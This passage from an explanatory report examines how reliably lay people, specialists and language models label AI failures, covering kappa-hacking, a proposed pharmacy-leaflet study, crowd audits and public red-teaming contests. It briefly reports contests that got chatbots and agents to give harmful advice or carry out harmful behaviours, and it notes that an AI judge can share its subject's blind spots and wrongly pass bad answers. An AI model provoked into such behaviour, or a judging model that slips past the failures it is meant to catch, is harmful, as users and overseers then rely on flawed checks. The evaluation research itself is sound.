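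Conry-Murray and colleagues call this kind of practice "kappa-hacking" and simulated several forms of it. In one, six mediocre coders had an overall κ of 0.64, but a researcher who reported only the pair that agreed best could claim at least 0.70 in 52% of the simulations. Adding trivial categories also raises κ. When a quarter of the items were blanks that both coders marked "missing", the κ of two mediocre coders rose from 0.37 to 0.55. A study of AI failures could inflate its κ this way by accident if it included many empty or refused answers that anyone could label.

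Their remedy is to decide in advance when practice ends. The test might begin once all coders have agreed on more than 90% of a practice set twice in a row, or on a fixed date. If the test goes badly, the researchers may revise the codebook and run another test on new answers, but they should report every result. Readers currently have little chance to check. Conry-Murray and colleagues found that only 46 of 200 recent psychology articles that used human coding had published a codebook with enough detail.

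### A complete design

The following study would test the claim about medicine leaflets, along with one easier category and one harder one.

The researchers collect 240 conversations in which people asked chatbots about common medicines, and show coders each conversation with the medicine's leaflet. Coders answer yes or no to whether the chatbot contradicts itself, whether it misreports the leaflet, and whether its advice, or its failure to give advice, could harm the person asking. The answer to each question is "yes" for about a quarter of the conversations. The researchers choose harmful cases that coders can't judge from the leaflet alone, so they expect lay coders to do worst on the third question.

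**Reference labels.** Three pharmacists with no other role in the study label everything independently, with as much time and as many reference books as they like. They quote the words that justify each label so that others can check it. They then settle their differences, and the researchers report how well the three agreed before that.

The study recruits 40 software engineers with no clinical training, 40 pharmacists with no technical training and 80 lay coders with neither kind of training. Half of the lay coders come from Prolific and half from libraries and community groups. All coders see the same plainly worded advert.

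**Training.** Within each group, the researchers randomly assign half the coders to short training and half to long. Short training is 15 minutes with the codebook and a few examples. Long training lasts two hours and adds practice, with feedback, on conversations that are not in the test. Everyone then takes the same qualification test, which has no pass mark. Randomising the specialists too shows whether training helps lay people catch up or helps everyone equally.

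Each person codes 60 conversations in random order, without seeing anyone else's labels. Every conversation gets labels from ten lay coders and five of each kind of specialist at each level of training. A random quarter of every group works under supervision. At three minutes per conversation, each person codes for three hours. Paying lay coders $15 an hour and specialists, say, $60 would cost about $25,000 in total, excluding platform fees and the pharmacists' reference labels.

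The main outcome for each question is the average of two rates: the share of failures a coder finds and the share of sound conversations the coder passes. Someone who guesses or always gives the same answer scores about 50%. The researchers also report α within each group, the time coders took, how many dropped out, and the difference between supervised and unsupervised coders. To check whether drop-outs affect the conclusion, they repeat the analysis with a score of 50% for everyone who left.

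**Success and failure.** The main comparison is between lay coders and engineers who both had the long training. Lay coders succeed on a question if they average at least 75% and the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −10 points. They fail if they average below 75%, or if the whole interval lies below −10 points. Anything else is unresolved. If coders' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is about ±5.5 points, which gives results like these:

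| Lay coders | Engineers | Difference (95% interval) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82% | 85% | −3 (−8.5 to 2.5) | Success |
| 78% | 85% | −7 (−12.5 to −1.5) | Unresolved |
| 76% | 94% | −18 (−23.5 to −12.5) | Failure |
| 64% | 66% | −2 (−7.5 to 3.5) | Failure |

In the last row, lay coders match the engineers but neither group is good enough. The limits of 75% and 10 points are judgements, and researchers should register them publicly before anyone starts coding. A hospital deciding which answers to withdraw might demand far more than 75% on the question about harm.

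If the lay coders do badly on harm, the other groups' results help explain why. If the engineers also do badly but the pharmacists do well, the problem is probably a lack of medical knowledge, which more training in the codebook is unlikely to fix. If all three groups do badly, the problem is more likely to be the definition of harm or the reference labels.

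## What this implies for crowd-sourced and multidisciplinary evaluation of AI

A study like the one just described would show how well lay people label conversations researchers give them. Organisations that open their evaluation to the public usually want help with an earlier step, finding failures that nobody has collected yet. Someone then has to classify and check what people find. Existing programmes show that the public can find many failures, but they have published very little about how reliably anyone classified them.

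### Looking for bias in an image generator

WeAudit is a website where users look for harmful or biased output from programs that generate images from text. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it with 45 students at an American university. The students spent 40 minutes testing one such program, Stable Diffusion, then had three weeks to discuss their findings on a forum. They wrote 164 reports.

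WeAudit can show the pictures generated from two descriptions side by side, and 74% of the reports involved a comparison. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were clearly better in quality. The student reported this as unfair. The Yandex assessors also found more translation errors when they saw two versions at once.

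The students classified their own findings by choosing tags for the type of harm and the group affected, or by making new tags. The study did not test whether a second person would have chosen the same tags. Instead, 84 Prolific workers checked the reports. On average, 80.35% of a report's checkers said they could understand why its writer found the pictures harmful. This percentage does not measure the reliability of the tags, because someone can understand a complaint without agreeing with it, or without agreeing on whether the problem is stereotyping or erasure.

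Most low-scoring reports were unclear. But a few described harms that everyone on the research team understood and most checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people in marginalised groups that had few members among the checkers. If so, a majority vote would have thrown out some of the reports that this kind of programme needs most.

More than half of the 45 students were studying computer science or engineering, so the results don't show what people without technical training would find. Better evidence on that comes from an earlier stage of the research, in which Deng and colleagues watched 11 people aged 18 to 80, recruited through local advertising sites, test the same image generator. Ten had never used an image generator. Participants often sensed that something was off, but all 11 struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why. WeAudit's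 report form therefore prompts users to describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed.

### Red teaming as a public event

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, a crowd of over 2,000 people, students among them, tried to break chatbots made by companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*

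Later events recruited more widely. In autumn 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the American standards institute NIST ran an online contest open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe its three tasks: getting a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. Anyone who knows the plot can confirm a spoiler, and anyone can check a travel error against a timetable, but it may take a dietitian to confirm that food advice is harmful.

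The organisers picked participants for a second event, at a security conference, from the contest's 30 highest scorers. The participants attacked office software using six risk categories from a NIST framework, and had to judge how useful the categories were. They had shown they were good at provoking failures, which is a different skill from classifying them. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisers, give no figures for how consistently anyone applied the categories.

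Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, also worked with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Experts in culture, language and AI from nine Asian countries tested four language models for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. They produced over 1,000 successful prompts, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, and members of the public then took part online. IMDA (2025) thanks annotators separately from red teamers, so judging the output seems to have been a separate job.

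*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were weaker in regional languages, where participants had more successes than in English. The number of successes also depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so a fair comparison needs both numbers. Still, a team that reads only English could not have found the failures in regional languages.

The 2026 challenge had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and tested whether AI apps leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Leaks should be easier to classify than stereotypes. If an app reveals a phone number it was told to withhold, any coder with the app's instructions can confirm the leak, whereas recognising a stereotype takes some knowledge of the group and the country.

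The largest of these events was a month-long contest in spring 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan (2025) with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. Because the participants were competing for $171,800 in prizes, this rate can't tell us how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

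### An incident database with editors

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of harm from the public, but its editors decide what counts as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 published reports. An incident can be an alleged harm or a near miss, such as a self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone. A danger that has not yet led to either is an "issue".

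Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits, and many children went into foster care. This could count as one incident or as one per family. A translation program may also produce the same sexist translation for thousands of people. Paeth and colleagues suggest recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. The number of incidents is therefore a poor estimate of how many times AI has caused harm.

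Annotators have classified some of the incidents in more detail, applying a scheme for types of harm to 214 incidents and one for technical causes to 188. The scheme for causes separates what is known from what is likely, because public reports seldom contain enough technical detail to establish a cause. Paeth and colleagues studied the incidents that were hardest to fit into the guidelines. Their study was qualitative and did not measure how often two editors would make the same decision.

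### Dividing the work

These programmes suggest that users could report and describe failures, domain specialists could judge whether the AI's answers were correct, and technical specialists could work out the causes. In the fever syrup example, the mother would report that the chatbot gave two different doses, a pharmacist would say which was dangerous, and an engineer would find out why the answer changed.

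The argument for having users report failures is that they notice things specialists miss. The student from Pakistan and the Singapore experts are good examples, but neither programme gave a team of AI specialists the same task and time, so nobody knows how much the specialists would have missed. Users can also have narrow interests. In WeAudit, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. Students who viewed more of the website's examples reported harms at a higher rate, but many of their reports closely resembled those examples. Recruiting more users of the same kind would probably produce more reports about the same harms.

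Domain specialists are needed to judge correctness only when the coders' material doesn't settle the question. The Hausa speakers could judge medical answers fairly consistently without clinical training because they had a list of what each answer must and must not include. A programme can reserve its pharmacists for questions that no leaflet or guideline covers. It is also unclear who the specialist is for some harms. A disability lawyer may know less than a blind person about whether a reply to a blind user is patronising.

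The weakest part of the argument is the claim that technical specialists can attribute causes, because their training is of little use without access to the system. An engineer who reads a newspaper story about a chatbot is guessing at the cause, though probably guessing better than the journalist. Engineers at the company that made the chatbot can examine its logs and rerun the conversation, but they may prefer an explanation that blames the user. An independent engineer with the same access would be the best person to attribute the cause.

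The work can also go wrong when one group passes it to the next. Checkers and researchers found dozens of WeAudit's reports hard to interpret. Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI for online shopping, and some wanted to repeat a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. A useful report therefore needs the exact input, the full output, the system version and the user's goal. A lay reporter can supply most of this without choosing a category, and the website can record the version automatically.

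### Who decides what counts as a failure

Dividing the work this way could let specialists alone decide what counts as a failure. Suppose tenants complain that a housing chatbot treats them like suspects, asking for proof of everything they say. A lawyer finds that its answers are legally correct, and an engineer finds that it is working as designed. If the coding scheme has no category for how the chatbot treats people, the complaint won't appear in the results.

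Kennedy and colleagues similarly argue that companies' own red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might choose. Some of the practitioners who read WeAudit's reports said they would prioritise findings that had surprised other users. One explained that such findings could attract media attention. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected.

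One reply is that participants can help write the scheme. Disabled people helped define the categories in DisaBench, and Beyer argues that users need a shared vocabulary of their own. The tenants could add a category for "treats the user as a suspect", with examples and decision rules, so that the complaint is counted. Researchers could then test whether other tenants apply the category consistently. Participants would not vote on questions of fact, such as the notice period in a tenancy, which is set by law.

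But a company can count a failure and still do nothing about it. Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) finds that the documents of four urban planning projects that used AI mostly recorded participants' contributions as narrative and rarely linked them to particular changes. Mushkani proposes a public-style ledger that connects each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that can be rerun on later versions. Community representatives could also receive the right to pause a feature. This would give participants real power, but so far Mushkani has checked only the format of the records and has left testing in practice for later.

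### Language models as coders

Language models may be better and cheaper coders than lay people. They agreed with experts more than the crowd did in the empathy study, and a system built from them found more translation errors than either human group in the Yandex study. There is also a direct test on AI incidents, but it is very small.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. In the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents under five schemes. Their agreement (weighted κ) was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for risk level under the European Union's AI Act. The reviewers then resolved their differences, and the researchers compared eight models' labels with their consensus.

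Several models matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on severity, broad type of risk and cause. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With all five suggestions applied, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every scheme.

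The final result came from the same ten incidents that the researchers had used to improve the instructions. They acknowledge this and plan to test the new instructions on other incidents. The comparison also favours the models, because it compares their agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose the reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten, and the consensus matches those six answers and each reviewer's answer on two of the other four. Each reviewer matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matched it on six would equal the human baseline, even though it did worse than both reviewers. Because the reviewers helped write the consensus, the fairest comparison would be between a model and a third reviewer who did not help write it.

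*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* relies on language models far more heavily. Opus 4.6 tagged 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and recorded a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The researchers argue against unaided human review on the grounds that users asked about complex code, switched languages and assumed a deep knowledge of pop culture. This is a serious objection to giving lay coders randomly chosen conversations. It also applies to specialists, since a programmer may know nothing about pop culture. The objection is weaker when a programme sends each conversation to someone who knows the subject, or asks coders only whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

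The 79% share of invisible failures partly reflects how short many conversations were. In 63% of all the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. A programme that waited for users to complain would still miss many failures.

### Why a model's labels need an outside check

The agreement figures in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* compare two language models with each other, not with people. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations, their κ on whether there was a failure, and whether it was visible, was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when they instead read a summary of signals that they and a third model had tagged earlier. This doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because two models reading the same summary will probably agree more than two reading the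 conversations themselves, whether or not the summary is right.

A model may also share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. To estimate failure rates for newer systems, the same researchers had four recent models answer 2,000 of the old questions. One of the four, Opus 4.6, was also their annotator. If it has learned something false, it can give a wrong answer and then mark it correct. The researchers point out that their annotator was much more capable than the ChatGPT models it judged in the main study, an advantage it would not have when monitoring the newest models.

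Asking a person to approve a model's labels may be a weak check. Park and colleagues had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant, for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. In the assisted part, one AI agent suggested attacks, a second detected failures and a third drafted reports. The detector flagged 275 of the assistant's 310 responses. The students chose the same category as the detector for 264 of those 275, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

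Those 264 matches are weak evidence that the detector was right. The students counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, so in at least 213 of those matches they recorded the detector's failure category without counting the attack as a success. They may often have accepted the suggested category without thinking about it.

The average student's success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. But students judged their own success, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have changed how students interpreted the responses as well as improving their attacks. The detector and the shopping assistant also ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, so they could have missed some of the same problems.

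A better check is to have people label a random sample before they see the model's labels. The sample has to include conversations that the model passed, because people who review only flagged conversations can find false alarms but not missed failures. Specialists should label the conversations where the question requires expertise, and lay coders with the relevant documents should label the rest. Their labels can be wrong too, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reasons as the model's.

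People also supply experience that a model lacks. A language model may predict well whether wheelchair users will find a reply patronising, but evaluators can only check that prediction by asking wheelchair users. Evaluators have to repeat these checks whenever the judging model changes. Otherwise, an apparent improvement in a chatbot may only mean that the new judge is more lenient.

### What an evaluator can claim from lay labels

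An evaluator who wants to know how common a failure is needs a random sample of ordinary use. Red-teaming contests and incident databases don't provide one. Even with a good sample, coders' mistakes can bias the estimate. Suppose lay coders find 60% of the answers that contradict a document and wrongly flag 5% of the answers that don't. They code 1,000 answers from each of three chatbots:

| Actual failures | Failures found | False alarms | Apparent failure rate |
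| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (2%) | 12 | 49 | 6.1% |
| 100 (10%) | 60 | 45 | 10.5% |
| 200 (20%) | 120 | 40 | 16.0% |

The coders triple the failure rate of the best chatbot and understate that of the worst. The estimate for the middle one is nearly right, but only because the missed failures and the false alarms happen to almost cancel out. If the evaluator knows the coders' error rates, a simple formula corrects the bias:

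actual rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures found − false-alarm rate)

For the best chatbot this gives (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 2%. The error rates have to come from a sample with trustworthy reference labels, and small mistakes in those rates matter when failures are rare. If the evaluator assumed a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be almost 4%, nearly double the true rate.

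The corrected figure applies only to failures that the coders had the means to recognise. An evaluator could say that about 2% of a chatbot's answers contradicted the document, but not that only 2% were wrong, because an answer can agree with an outdated document and still be false.

Coding errors can leave the ranking of systems intact even when they distort the failure rates. The coders ranked the three chatbots correctly, although the worst one's failure rate appeared to be less than three times the best one's when it was actually ten times as high. But the ranking can also be wrong if one chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot, so evaluators should measure the coders' error rates separately for each system.

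Lay labels can help engineers decide which possible causes of a failure to test, though they can't establish the cause alone. If lay coders find that a chatbot contradicts itself about doses mostly in long conversations, engineers can ask it the same questions in short and long conversations to see whether length causes the contradictions.
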